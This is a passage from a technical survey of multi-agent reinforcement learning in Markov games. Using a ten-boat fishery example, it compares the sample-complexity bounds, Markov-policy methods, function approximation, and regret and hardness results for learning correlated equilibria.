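The players must also store their training history. Jin and colleagues count H · S · K · ΣA_i numbers, which is 100 billion for the ten boats after 10 million episodes. But in each episode, a boat changes its probabilities for only one stock level per season, so storing only the changes takes 5 billion numbers. This is still more than the 1.95 billion needed for a table with a probability for every joint action in each state and season. With eleven boats, the table would be larger than the history, at 9.8 billion numbers compared with 5.5 billion.

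The combined policy depends on the states visited earlier in play, so it is not Markov. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) presents a version of V-learning that produces Markov policies.

### Earnings during training

The theorem applies only to the combined policy. The policies from the last episode need not be close to an equilibrium, and the players may receive very little reward while they learn. Regret is low in each state, but only as measured with the players' own estimates of the next state's value, which can be far too high.

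In the running example, these estimates don't help the boats for a long time. Even with c and ι set to 1, the bonus stays above 1 until a state has been visited 5,000 times at the same step. Until then, every value stays at its maximum, so the estimates for the next season are the same for a full bay and an empty one. So for at least the first 5,000 episodes, the boats learn only from their immediate earnings. If heavy fishing pays best in the short run, they learn to fish heavily even where this ruins the bay.

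This does no lasting harm in a computer model that restarts after every episode. Boats in a real bay would bear the losses themselves.

### Q-FTRL: learning with a simulator

Q-FTRL, by Li and colleagues, also lets each player learn from their own actions, but it uses a simulator. The algorithm begins at the last step and finishes each step completely before moving to the one before it. At each step, it repeats the following for K rounds:

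1. **Sample.** For every state and each of their own actions, each player draws the other players' actions from their current policies and makes one call to the simulator.
2. **Estimate.** The player adds the reward to the final value of the next state, then moves their estimate for that action towards this sum.
3. **Update the policy.** The player makes each action's probability proportional to exp(η · estimate), where η is a learning rate.

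After the last round, each player computes a value for every state by adding a bonus to a weighted average over the rounds. The player then uses these values for the preceding step.

With ten boats, five levels of fishing and 20 stock levels, each round takes 1,000 calls. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an ε-approximate CCE takes H³/ε² = 1,000 rounds per season, so ten seasons take 10 million calls. In general, the bound is

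H⁴ · S · ΣA_i / ε² samples.

At each stock level and season, the boats make 50,000 calls, so they try at most 0.5% of the 9,765,625 joint actions. That is enough because each boat needs only the average result of each of its own actions against the others' policies. The boats concentrate their samples on combinations that those policies produce, whereas the plug-in approach samples all joint actions equally.

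To use the result, the players draw one of the rounds at each step, with fixed weights, and each follows their policy from that round. They still need shared random numbers, but the draw does not depend on earlier states, so the output is a Markov policy. The boats have to store only 10 million probabilities.

### What the simulator buys

In V-learning, the values for later steps keep changing while the players learn the earlier ones. Q-FTRL uses a simulator that can start in any state, so it can finish learning the later steps first. Its players never learn from outdated values or replay old episodes to match them. Its guarantee also holds from every starting state, including states the players would rarely reach in ordinary play.

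The simulator also shows each player the result of every action available to them in each round. V-learning has to estimate the results of actions the player did not choose, which makes its estimates noisier.

Li and colleagues reduce the number of samples further with a bonus that depends on how much the estimates vary. A player's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. The contributions of the H individual steps add up to this variance, whereas bounding each contribution separately by order H² would give a total of order H³. To use this fact, they prove a new regret bound for FTRL that depends on the variance of the losses rather than their maximum size.

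For the ten boats, the bound for Q-FTRL is 10 million steps, compared with 100 million for V-learning. Q-FTRL's bound is smaller by a factor of H² = 100 but larger by a factor of 10 because it contains the sum of all the A_i instead of the largest one. If all players have the same number of actions, Q-FTRL has the smaller bound when there are fewer than H² players. With ten seasons and more than 100 boats, V-learning has the smaller bound even without a simulator.

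### When the Q-FTRL bound is optimal

The bound for Q-FTRL exceeds the lower bound for learning with a simulator by a factor of ΣA_i / A, which is at most the number of players. Q-FTRL is therefore optimal up to constants and logarithms if the number of players is fixed or grows only logarithmically with the other quantities. It is also close to optimal if one player has most of the actions. The factor is 1.18 for a regulator with 100 possible quotas and nine boats with two actions each, compared with 10 for the ten identical boats.

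This holds with no minimum number of samples and for every ε up to H, while the result for the plug-in approach holds only for ε up to √H.

However, the logarithmic factors are large. The bound for Q-FTRL contains the fourth power of a logarithm, while the bounds for V-learning and the plug-in approach contain only the first power. The next table includes these factors for the ten boats, with ε = 1 and a 1% probability of failure. It sets all other constants to 1, although their true values are larger.

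| Method | Steps or samples without logarithms | With logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| V-learning | 100 million | 3.3 billion |
| Q-FTRL | 10 million | 11 trillion |
| Plug-in approach | 1.95 trillion | 71 trillion |

With the logarithms included, V-learning has the smallest bound, and Q-FTRL improves on the plug-in approach by a factor of only about 6.5. The advantage over the plug-in approach grows quickly with each additional boat. These are worst-case guarantees, and the fourth power may come more from the proof than from the algorithm.

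### Gaps that remain

In their November 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues still list the factor ΣA_i / A as an open problem for learning with a simulator. They expect that a better algorithm can remove it, because V-learning already depends only on the largest A_i.

Less is known about learning from episodes, where the V-learning bound for a CCE is still H² times the general lower bound. Chen and colleagues report that nobody knows whether H³ is achievable, as it is for a single player, or whether a stronger dependence on H is unavoidable with several players. Narrowing the gap would require either a sharper analysis of the algorithms or harder example games for the lower bound, and both have proved difficult to find.

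One possible route is to extend the variance-based regret bound of Li and colleagues to players who see only the result of their chosen action. Their proof assumes that a player sees the results of all actions in every round, which V-learning cannot provide. Li and colleagues also left open how to reduce the dependence on H for a CE without increasing the dependence on the number of actions.

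## Obtaining Markov policies and handling large state spaces

V-learning's policy depends on the states visited earlier in play, and to carry it out the boats must store billions of numbers from training. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step. It is also easier to check, because when nine boats follow a Markov policy, solving the tenth boat's single-player problem shows how much that boat could gain by deviating.

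Q-FTRL produces Markov policies by learning the later steps first, which is easy with a simulator that can start in any state. Players who can only play whole episodes can also learn in this order, but they must reach the states they want to study through play, which they can do by saving old policies that lead there. This technique also helps in games with too many states to list in a table.

### SPoCMAR: working backwards without a simulator

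Daskalakis and colleagues developed the first algorithm that learns a Markov CCE from episodes without a cost that grows exponentially with the number of players. The algorithm, SPoCMAR, keeps a list of well-visited combinations of state and step. For each one it stores a cover policy, a joint policy that reaches that state at that step with at least some small probability p. The list is empty at first. Each stage then works as follows:

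1. **Reach the step.** Start with the last step and work backwards. To learn step h, the players follow a cover policy for the first h − 1 steps and let bandit algorithms choose their actions at step h. They play K episodes with each cover policy for that step, and K more in which they act at random until step h.
2. **Learn.** In a well-visited state, each player's bandit algorithm learns from the reward plus the value of the next state. In any other state, the players assume that they will earn the maximum reward from then on, whatever they do.
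3. **Fix the policy.** The new policy for a state at step h picks uniformly among the joint actions that the players took there during this stage. The average result becomes the state's value, and the players move on to step h − 1.
4. **Look for new states.** Once all steps have a policy, the players follow it for many episodes and count the states they reach. If it reaches a new combination of state and step often enough, it becomes the cover policy for that combination, and another stage begins. Otherwise the algorithm stops and returns this policy.

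The boats have 200 combinations of stock level and season, so there are at most 201 stages.

When the boats learn what to do in season 6, their policy for seasons 7 to 10 is already fixed for that stage. The value of a stock level in season 7 is therefore what the boats get by following one particular policy, and they can get it without replaying old episodes.

As in R-max, the optimistic assumption leads the players to seek out unfamiliar states. It also protects the final policy against deviations. When the algorithm stops, its policy rarely reaches an unfamiliar state, so a boat that follows it earns nearly what the players estimated. A boat that deviates may reach unfamiliar states, but it cannot earn more than estimated because the estimates assign those states the maximum reward.

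This guarantee applies only to play from the usual starting state. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that an equilibrium that holds from every state cannot be learned from episodes, since some states may be unreachable.

SPoCMAR needs at most H^10 · S^3 · A / ε^3 episodes, or H^11 · S^3 · A / ε^3 steps, where A is the largest number of actions that any player has. Most other bounds grow like 1/ε². The extra factor of 1/ε comes from the threshold p. If p is 1/2,000, the boats may ignore up to 200 combinations that each occur less than once in 2,000 episodes, and a boat loses at most 200 · (1/2,000) · 10 = 1 as a result. A smaller ε requires a smaller p, so the boats can ignore only rarer combinations. If a cover policy reaches a state only once in 2,000 episodes, each observation of that state takes about 2,000 episodes. The number of observations needed grows like 1/ε², and the number of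 episodes per observation grows like 1/ε.

### Policy replay

Two groups independently found a cheaper method in 2023. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, call it policy replay and contrast it with experience replay, in which a learner keeps old observations and adds new ones to them. Old observations become misleading when the other players change. What a boat earned from heavy fishing while the others fished lightly tells it little about a season in which everybody fishes heavily. However, a policy that once brought the stock to level 12 by season 4 will still do so. Policy replay therefore keeps the old policies and collects new observations with them:

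1. **Keep a record.** Store every earlier joint policy together with the number of episodes for which the players used it.
2. **Retrain from the last step backwards.** For step h, draw an old policy with probability proportional to its number of episodes and follow it for the first h − 1 steps. At step h, the players' bandit algorithms choose the actions. Repeat this for as many episodes as the record contains.
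3. **Estimate values.** For each state, compute an upper value by adding a bonus to the average result, and a lower value to compare it with. Fix the policy for step h as an equal mixture of the bandit algorithms' policies at each visit, then go to step h − 1.
4. **Play the new policy.** Follow it from the start of the game until the total number of visits to some state at some step has about doubled. Add the policy to the record and return to step 2.

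At the end, the players choose the policy with the smallest gap between the upper and lower values at the start.

The bound of H^6 · S^2 · A / ε² episodes follows from this procedure. A visit count can double only a logarithmic number of times, so the players retrain about H · S = 200 times, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each retraining covers ten steps and uses up to H^4 · S · A / ε² = 1 million episodes per step, which gives 2 billion episodes in total.

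SPoCMAR plays the same number of episodes with every cover policy, and that number must be large enough for the rarest state they cover. Policy replay has no such threshold because it draws old policies in proportion to their use, so the players collect many observations in states they often reach and few in states that hardly affect their rewards. This removes the extra factor of 1/ε.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, by Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin, proves the same bound with a similar algorithm and shows why the players should retrain only occasionally. The method needs about 1/ε² rounds of play, and each retraining takes up to about 1/ε² episodes, so retraining after every round would raise the number of episodes to about 1/ε⁴.

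Cui and colleagues' method can also learn a Markov CE if the bandit algorithms have low swap regret. The bound is then H⁶ · S² · A² / ε² episodes, or 10 billion for the ten boats.

### Comparing the costs

The table compares the bounds for ten boats with ε = 1, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Episodes | Ten boats | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | H^5 · S · A / ε² | 10 million | depends on history |
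| Policy replay | H^6 · S^2 · A / ε² | 2 billion | Markov |
| Optimistic Nash value iteration | H^4 · S^2 · A_1 · … · A_m / ε² | 39 trillion | Markov |
| SPoCMAR | H^10 · S^3 · A / ε^3 | 400 trillion | Markov |

SPoCMAR's bound does not grow exponentially with the number of players, yet for ten boats it is ten times as large as the bound for trying every joint action. The two are equal when

5^m = H^6 · S · A = 100 million,

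which lies between 11 and 12 boats. With 11 boats, trying every joint action takes 195 trillion episodes, and with 12 it takes 977 trillion. SPoCMAR therefore has the smaller bound only from 12 boats on, or from 13 if ε is 0.1. Cui and colleagues list its bound with H^11, which matches the number of steps. If that figure counted episodes, the switch at ε = 1 would also come at 13 boats. Policy replay has a smaller bound than optimistic Nash value iteration from four boats on.

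Learning a Markov policy by policy replay takes H · S = 200 times as many episodes as learning a policy by V-learning, but the resulting policy takes less space to store. The last retraining uses about 1 million episodes per season, and each episode changes 50 probabilities, so the boats store 500 million numbers instead of 5 billion.

V-learning needs shared random numbers only to carry out the final policy, but SPoCMAR and policy replay also need them during training, so that all players follow the same earlier policy. This extra coordination may be hard to avoid in discounted games. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves a conditional hardness result for players who learn independently in such games.

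### States that multiply with the players

All these bounds contain S, and S usually grows with the number of players too. Suppose each boat has its own weather, which is calm, windy, foggy or stormy and changes at random every season. The state now includes the stock level and the weather at all ten boats, so there are 20 · 4^10, or about 21 million, states. V-learning's bound rises from 10 million to about 10 trillion episodes, and each additional boat multiplies it by four. The bound for policy replay is about 2 × 10^21 episodes. Avoiding the product of the players' action counts therefore helps little when the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of players.

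The usual remedy in single-player reinforcement learning is function approximation. Instead of storing a value for every state and action, the learner describes them by a list of d numbers, called features, and estimates values from these. In linear function approximation, the estimate is a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = θ_1 · φ_1(s, a) + … + θ_d · φ_d(s, a).

The learner knows the features φ_k and has to find only the d weights at each step. An observation in one state then improves the estimates in all states with similar features.

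Earlier extensions to many players approximated the value of each joint action. In the ordinary ten-boat game, with 20 stock levels and five actions per boat, a separate feature for each combination of state and joint action would require 195 million features. Both 2023 papers instead let each player approximate only Q_i(s, a_i), the expected total reward for their own action, averaged over what the others do. A boat then needs at most 20 · 5 = 100 features. Practical neural-network systems such as independent PPO make a similar choice, and Cui and colleagues set out to explain why such systems perform well.

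This average depends on the other players' policies, which change during learning, so the features must describe a player's values well for many such policies.

### When can a player's own values stay linear?

Wang and colleagues prove that assuming Q_i is linear in the same d features, whatever the other players do, is too restrictive for games with many states. If the assumption holds for every policy of the other players and for all possible values of the next states, then the players' actions can affect the transitions in at most d · m states.

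Suppose the other players' behaviour in a state s* affects what happens next, and they follow one of two policies that differ only in s*. The player's values have one weight vector under each policy, and v is the difference between the two vectors.

- In every state except s*, the two policies are the same, so the weighted sum of the features with weights v is zero.
- In s*, the policies lead to different results, so for some action this sum is not zero.

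The features of that action in s* therefore cannot be a combination of features from other states. Because each feature list has d numbers, at most d states can have this property for each player, or d · m states across all m players. With ten boats and ten features each, fishing could affect the stock in at most 100 of the 21 million states.

The assumption can still help when there are many actions. Suppose a single-season game has 20 fishing grounds, and each boat may visit any set of them. Each boat then has 2^20, or about a million, possible actions. If a boat's earnings at each ground depend only on how many boats go there, its total earnings are the sum of its earnings at the grounds it visits, so 20 features are enough whatever the other boats do. Cui and colleagues show this for congestion games, in which players share facilities such as roads.

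For games with many states, Wang and colleagues require linearity only for policies in which each of the other players chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of that player's own features. Cui and colleagues require it only for the policies that their algorithm evaluates while it runs.

These assumptions are weaker, but they can easily fail. Suppose a boat uses one feature for each combination of stock level, its own weather and its fishing level, 400 in all. If the other boats ignore the weather, these features describe the boat's values exactly. But if the others stay in port during storms, the boat's values also depend on their weather, which its features leave out. Wang and colleagues' restriction does not exclude this case, because the other boats' features include their own weather.

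One solution is for all boats to use only the stock level and their own fishing level. Their learned policies then ignore the weather, so no boat needs to predict how the others will react to it. The features still miss any direct effect of the weather on a boat's earnings, but Cui and colleagues' theorem allows for such errors. If the weather changes earnings by at most 0.001 per season and does not affect the stock, the theorem adds at most 0.4 to the boats' permitted error of 1. An effect of 0.01 per season could add as much as 4, which would make the guarantee nearly useless.

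### Learning with linear values

Both groups combine policy replay with regression. The players use old policies to reach a step, collect new observations there, and fit their weights to the observed rewards plus the values of the next states. Each player decides when to retrain by measuring how much new information the recent episodes contain about its own features. The players can no longer wait for the number of visits to a state to double, since they may never see most states twice. Players with different features need to retrain at different times, so a player must send the others a short signal when it is time to retrain.

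Replacing the bandit algorithms is harder. V-learning runs a separate one in every state, which is impossible with 21 million states that the boats rarely revisit. A single algorithm would have to keep regret low in all states at once, while seeing only the result of the chosen action and facing opponents whose strategies keep changing. No known bandit algorithm guaranteed low regret under these conditions.

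Cui and colleagues use the fact that all players run the same program. The players keep their policies fixed while they collect a batch of new episodes. Each player uses the batch to estimate the results of all their own actions, and an ordinary no-regret algorithm can then update the policies. Collecting a new batch for each update takes many episodes, and the bound grows like 1/ε⁴.

Wang and colleagues use only one new observation per player for each update. A player learning step h picks an action uniformly at random while the others follow their current policies. Under the learned policy, a player adds a small random disturbance to the sum of all weights estimated so far, then takes the action with the highest weighted sum. This keeps regret low and ensures that the policies are the kind of mixtures for which the linearity assumption holds. The bound grows as 1/ε², but random exploration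 introduces a factor of A^5.

The computation takes polynomial time and does not require a list of all states. The players compute values only for states that occur in their data. To act, a boat draws one random disturbance and compares five weighted sums.

| Work | Bound for a CCE | Ten boats with d = 10 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | m^4 · H^10 · d^4 / ε⁴ episodes | 10^18 |
| Wang and colleagues | m² · H^6 · d^4 · A^5 / ε² episodes | 3 × 10^15 |

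For ten boats and ε = 1, the bound of Cui and colleagues is smaller when each boat has at least 16 actions. The comparison is rough because the two papers assume linearity for different policies.

Both numbers are far larger than V-learning's 10 trillion episodes for the same ten boats with their weather. The linear methods gain an advantage only as the number of boats grows, because their bounds increase polynomially while V-learning's quadruples with each boat. If ten features per boat were enough, the bound of Wang and colleagues would be smaller than V-learning's from 15 boats on. Using one feature for each table entry gives no advantage. With 20 states and five actions, this gives d = 100 and a bound of 3 × 10^19 episodes, compared with 2 billion for policy replay with a table.

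### Avoiding the cost of random exploration

*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) combines the advantages of both methods. Its bound grows as 1/ε², is polynomial in the number of players, and depends only logarithmically on the number of actions.

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues needs an upper bound, known before the players see the data, on how much a player could still gain by deviating. Random exploration makes such a bound possible. Dai and colleagues let the bound depend on the data, so the players can explore with policies they have already learned. The bound may be far too high in an unlucky run, even if it is low on average.

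The players therefore repeat the training for each step several times. For each state, they keep the policy from the run in which the players' limits have the lowest sum. In any one run, this sum is at most twice its average with probability at least 1/2. After seven runs, the chance that every sum exceeds twice the average is at most 1/128. To be 99% certain that all 21 million states have at least one run within this bound, the players need about 31 runs. All players must use the same run in a given state, because each player's limit holds only against the policies that the others learned in that run.

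The number of runs and the bound both grow with log S. This hardly matters for 21 million states, but the guarantee does not cover infinite state spaces, such as those with continuous positions or speeds.

With a limited simulator, the learner needs even fewer samples. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) assumes that the learner can return to any state it has already visited and draw new next states from there. Dai and colleagues report its bound as m² · d² · H^6 / ε² samples, which is 10 billion for ten boats with ten features each. This bound also does not depend polynomially on the number of actions, unless the number of states is exponential in d · A. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can achieve 1/ε² without either log S or a polynomial dependence on the number of actions.

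*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) applies linear function approximation to robust games, in which players want policies that still work if the transition probabilities differ from those they learned.

### Other functions and weaker guarantees

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for nonlinear functions. Each player starts with a fixed list of policies and a set of functions that might describe the policies' values. In each round, all players draw a policy from their lists. Each player then estimates how well every policy on their list would do against the others' current choices, and makes the better ones more likely to be drawn.

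The number of episodes grows like 1/ε⁴ and depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. One boat has 5^200 deterministic Markov policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 322. Computing time is the main obstacle, because the algorithm updates a probability for each policy on the list.

The result is also weaker than a CCE because it only rules out gains from switching to another policy on a player's own list. The difference can be large even if the list contains every Markov policy. Wang and colleagues construct a game in which no player can gain by switching to a Markov policy, but a player who uses the history can gain at least H/4, a quarter of the maximum total. The history helps because the others' earlier actions can reveal which policies they drew at the start.

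The method covers some games that the linear algorithms probably cannot handle, such as linear quadratic games. In these games, states and actions are continuous, the next state is a linear function of both plus noise, and rewards are quadratic.

### Exploring without bonuses

Most of these algorithms explore by adding a bonus to uncertain values. The bonus has to match the type of function, and nobody knows how to compute a reliable one for a large neural network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, propose VMG, which learns a model of the whole game and builds the incentive to explore into the way it estimates that model. Each round has three parts:

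1. **Solve the estimated game.** Compute an equilibrium of the current model.
2. **Update the model.** Look for a model that fits the data well and in which the players could earn a lot by best responding to the others' current policies. A number α sets the weight of this second goal.
3. **Test the deviations.** For each player, play the best response under the new model while the others keep their current policies, and add the results to the data.

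In the two-season bay, suppose the current equilibrium has boat 1 fishing heavily and boat 2 fishing lightly, and the boats do not know what happens if both fish heavily. Let x be the model's estimate of boat 2's total in that case. The true total is 1.1, and boat 2 earns 1.3 from fishing lightly. After n trials with an average of 1.1, the model chooses the x that minimises

n · (x − 1.1)² − α · max(x, 1.3).

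With few trials, a high estimate reduces accuracy only slightly. The model then sets x to 1.1 + α/(2n) or to its maximum of 2, whichever is lower. Heavy fishing looks attractive to boat 2, so the boats try it. After 1.25 · α trials, the poor fit outweighs the incentive and the estimate drops to 1.1. For α = 80, the boats stop fishing heavily after 100 trials. The calculation does not require a separate measure of uncertainty.

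The proven bound for a CCE is m · d² · H^3 / ε² episodes. It holds for linear mixture models, in which the true transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known models. For example, biologists might have ten models of how the fish stock responds to fishing, and the boats would only have to learn the weight of each one. With d = 10, the bound is 1 million episodes for the ten boats. Yang and colleagues designed VMG to also run with neural networks, but their guarantees are for linear models.

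Here d is the number of parameters describing the transitions of the whole game, including the effects of all joint actions. This approach works well if the boats already have good candidate models. If they know nothing about how their catches combine, they need at least one parameter for each combination of stock level and joint action. Then d is at least 195 million, and the bound rises to about 4 × 10^20 episodes, far more than the bound for optimistic Nash value iteration, which tries every joint action.

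## Players who learn separately or face unpredictable opponents

So far, the algorithms that avoid the curse of multiagents have assumed that all players run the same program and can share random numbers. Ten boats with ten owners may meet neither condition. One crew may fish by its own rules, in which case another boat's owner wants to do well whatever the other boats do. Or the owners may install the same software but refuse to share a seed with competitors. They still want an equilibrium, but each has to choose policies separately.

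Low regret would achieve both goals. In a stochastic game, player i's regret after K episodes is

Regret_i(K) = max over policies π′ of Σ_k [ V_i(π′, π^k_−i) − V_i(π^k) ],

where π^k is the joint policy in episode k and π′ may depend on the history. If every player's regret is at most ε · K, a uniform draw from the K joint policies is an ε-approximate CCE, as in a one-shot game. The players need no seed to carry out this mixture, because they have already played it, one policy per episode.

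### Low regret against any opponent is NP-hard

Once the other players fix their policies for an episode, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-player problem, but arbitrary opponents can change its rewards and transitions from one episode to the next. Brown proves that no algorithm with polynomial computing time per episode can guarantee low regret in this setting, measured against the best policy that depends on the state and step, even if each episode has only three steps. The result holds if efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems.

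The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x or y or not z". Each clause becomes one kind of episode:

1. The first state stands for the first variable in the clause, and the player chooses true or false for it.
2. If this choice satisfies the clause, the player earns 1 and nothing else happens in the episode. Otherwise, the player moves on to the second variable, and then to the third.
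3. If all three choices fail, the player earns 0.

Variable values that satisfy every clause of a 3-SAT formula correspond to a policy that earns 1 in every episode. If each episode uses a random clause, a player with low regret must earn almost 1 on average after polynomially many episodes. One of the player's policies would then give such values.

A policy that depends on the step could earn reward without a consistent assignment by giving a variable different values at different steps. Brown includes each clause in all six possible orders to prevent this, but that is not enough. For example, 20 clauses on five variables can together require every group of three variables to include at least one true and one false. No assignment satisfies them all, because at least three of the five variables must share a value. Yet a policy that always chooses true at step 1 and false at step 2 earns 1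 in every episode.

Adding episodes for "x or not x" and "not x or x" is enough to repair the proof. In each, the player chooses a value for x at one step and, if that value fails, chooses again at a later step. Only a policy that gives x the same value at both steps earns 1 in both episodes.

In a stochastic game, an opponent can create all these episodes by controlling the transitions, using a fourth step to select the clause. No efficient algorithm therefore has low regret against every opponent once there are four or more steps. This rules out the method that works in one-shot games, where players reach a CCE by each keeping their regret low. An efficient algorithm for finding a CCE must instead rely on the other players running it too, and it can do badly against some opponents.

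### Opponents who cost exponentially many episodes

Unlimited computing power does not solve the problem either. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions. They prove that regret over K episodes can be as large as a constant times

min( √(2^H · K), K ).

The example works like a combination lock with H binary digits. At each step, the learner sees one of two states and chooses one of two actions. Only one state lies on the path to a high reward, and the opponent swaps the states' labels at random in every episode. The learner finds out only at the end whether all H choices were correct. It has to guess among 2^H combinations, even though a fixed policy with the correct combination would open the lock every time.

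Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes about 100 · 2^H episodes in a game with H steps. This comes to 102,400 episodes for 10 steps and 110 trillion for 40.

Regret can grow exponentially with the horizon H even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove a regret lower bound of order min(K, 2^H) against an opponent with a fixed, history-dependent policy, even in a game with a constant number of states and actions. The opponent's memory acts as a hidden part of the state, since the learner sees each action but not the rule behind it. If the opponent instead draws one of H Markov policies at random in each episode, the lower bound is smaller only by a factor of H.

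Learning can take fewer episodes if the opponent reveals their whole policy after each one. Liu, Wang and Jin then achieve regret of about √(H⁴ · S² · A_1 · A_2 · K) against the best Markov policy. For two boats with 20 stock levels, five actions and ten seasons, average regret per episode falls to 1 after about 100 million episodes. But Liu, Wang and Jin also prove that achieving low regret remains computationally hard in this setting, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent draws from a small, known set of Markov policies. Competing with the best history-dependent policy can still take exponentially many episodes.

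### Weaker targets against unknown opponents

A learner can settle for the minimax value, the most a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In the two-season bay, a boat can guarantee 1.3 by fishing lightly in the first season. If the other boat always fishes lightly, the best response earns 1.8, but a learner that aims for the minimax value meets its target with 1.3.

Tian and colleagues reach this target with a variant of V-learning whose regret grows like K^(2/3). The average regret per episode falls like 1/K^(1/3), so making it ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many episodes. The learner does not see the opponents' actions, and the regret bound does not depend on how many actions they have. A boat can therefore treat the nine others as one opponent with 5^9 joint actions without increasing the bound.

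*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) proposes a more demanding target, the empirical Nash value, which is roughly the value of the game when the opponent is limited to the behaviour they actually showed. Against a boat that always fishes lightly, the target rises from 1.3 to 1.8. If the opponent switches among many policies, the target moves back towards the minimax value. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) reduces the growth of regret against this target to about √K, even if the opponent sees the learner's policy before choosing their own Markov policy for the episode.

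All these measures take the opponent's past policies as given. But if a boat had fished lightly from the start, its rival might have done the same. Policy regret accounts for such reactions by comparing the learner's earnings with what another policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to it. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that low policy regret is statistically hard to achieve in general. Policy regret can be limited to growth like √T over T episodes if the opponent remembers only a limited number of past policies and responds consistently to similar ones. Some steps of the algorithms still take too long to compute.

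### Parallel local learning

An algorithm can avoid Brown's hardness result if it works only when everybody runs it. Brown presents such an algorithm, parallel local learning (PLL). Each boat runs a bandit algorithm with low swap regret for every stock level and season, and adds the estimated value of the next state to each reward. The estimates start at their maximum. Play is divided into epochs, which are long batches of episodes:

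1. **Play.** Follow the bandit algorithms and count the visits to each state at each step.
2. **Lock.** Find the last step at which some state has newly received enough visits. Fix the values of all such states at that step to the average result.
3. **Reset.** Discard all values, counts and bandit algorithms for earlier steps, since they relied on values that have now changed.
4. **Repeat or stop.** Start another epoch unless no new state received enough visits.

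The output is a list of joint actions for each state and step, from which a mediator draws a recommendation. Drawing recommendations this way gives an approximate extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The boats need a shared signal to play this equilibrium, but not to learn it.

The resets make learning slow. A state at the last step locks only once, but each lock there can force the states one step earlier to start again, and so on back to the first step. Brown bounds the number of epochs by (S + 1)^H + 1, which is 17 trillion for the ten boats. Leaving out constants and logarithms, each epoch takes S⁶ · H¹³ · A³ / ε⁶ episodes, where A is the number of actions per player and ε is the permitted error per step. With ε = 0.1, which adds up to 1 over the whole game, that is 8 × 10^28 episodes per epoch. The number of players appears only in the logarithms.

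SPoCMAR later avoided the exponential dependence on H, but it needs shared random numbers during training.

Brown also gives a much faster version for games in which random play reaches every state at every step with probability at least p. The boats learn the last step first and work backwards, acting at random until they reach the step they are learning. They never have to reset anything, so H epochs are enough. For p = 0.01, the total is about 10^16 episodes. The number of episodes grows like 1/p^1.5, which is a problem if random fishing by ten boats nearly always empties the bay, because high stock levels late in the game are then very rare.

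Neither version has low regret while the boats are learning. If the boats share random numbers, they can follow the learned equilibrium afterwards long enough to make up for the early losses. Total swap regret over T episodes then grows like T^(6/7), or T^(4/5) in the faster version.

### A short list of separate policies reveals a Nash equilibrium

Players using V-learning or PLL still need a shared signal to play the policies they learn. They wouldn't need it if all players had low regret during training. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret for all players if PPAD-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Their result holds even if one computer controls all players and knows the game.

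For two players with Markov policies, the proof works as follows:

1. **Repeat a one-shot game.** Take any two-player game with k actions each and repeat it for k steps. The state records the last joint action, so both players can see what the other did.
2. **Assume a short list.** Suppose an algorithm outputs T joint policies, each of which lets the players randomise independently, and a uniform draw from this list is an approximate CCE.
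3. **Identify the draw.** A deviating player knows the list but not which policy was drawn. They give all T policies equal weight at first. After every step, they increase the weight of the policies that made the opponent's observed action likely. After a number of steps that grows like log T, the weighted average usually predicts the opponent's behaviour well.
4. **Best respond.** The player uses these predictions to choose the best action at each remaining step. If none of the policies were close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game at any state and step, at least one player could gain a lot in this way, and the list would not be an approximate CCE.

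The list must therefore contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A computer can find it by checking every policy at every state and step, so producing the list is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

The argument fails if the list is so long that play ends before the player can identify the draw. Foster and colleagues' theorem covers lists of length T < exp(ε² · k/32), with total rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For ε = 0.1, it covers a list of ten policies only if k is at least about 7,400. The theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows but does not determine what happens in a ten-season game.

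This proof could fail for history-dependent policies, because players could use them to punish anyone who deviates. To prevent this, Foster and colleagues add a third player, the kibitzer, who advises one of the other two to take a particular action. The kibitzer earns whatever the advised player would have gained by following the advice, and the advised player loses the same amount. The others cannot punish the kibitzer because it can always earn at least 0. The hardness result then extends to history-dependent policies in games with three players, but the two-player case remains open.

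A second theorem shows that, in games with m + 1 players, any algorithm that finds such a list with an error of about 1/m needs a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with m, unless the list itself is exponentially long. This holds even with unlimited computing power and a simulator that returns exact transition probabilities, and even though the numbers of states, steps and actions per player grow only polynomially with m. Requiring low regret from separately chosen policies therefore brings back the curse of multiagents.

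Neither theorem applies to V-learning's output, because that output is not a short list. The players redraw an earlier episode at every step, and Foster and colleagues bound the number of possible combinations by K^(K · H · S + 1). For the ten boats and 10 million training episodes, this bound has about 14 billion digits. The policies that the boats follow during training do form a short list, so V-learning cannot guarantee low regret during training unless PPAD-hard problems are easy.

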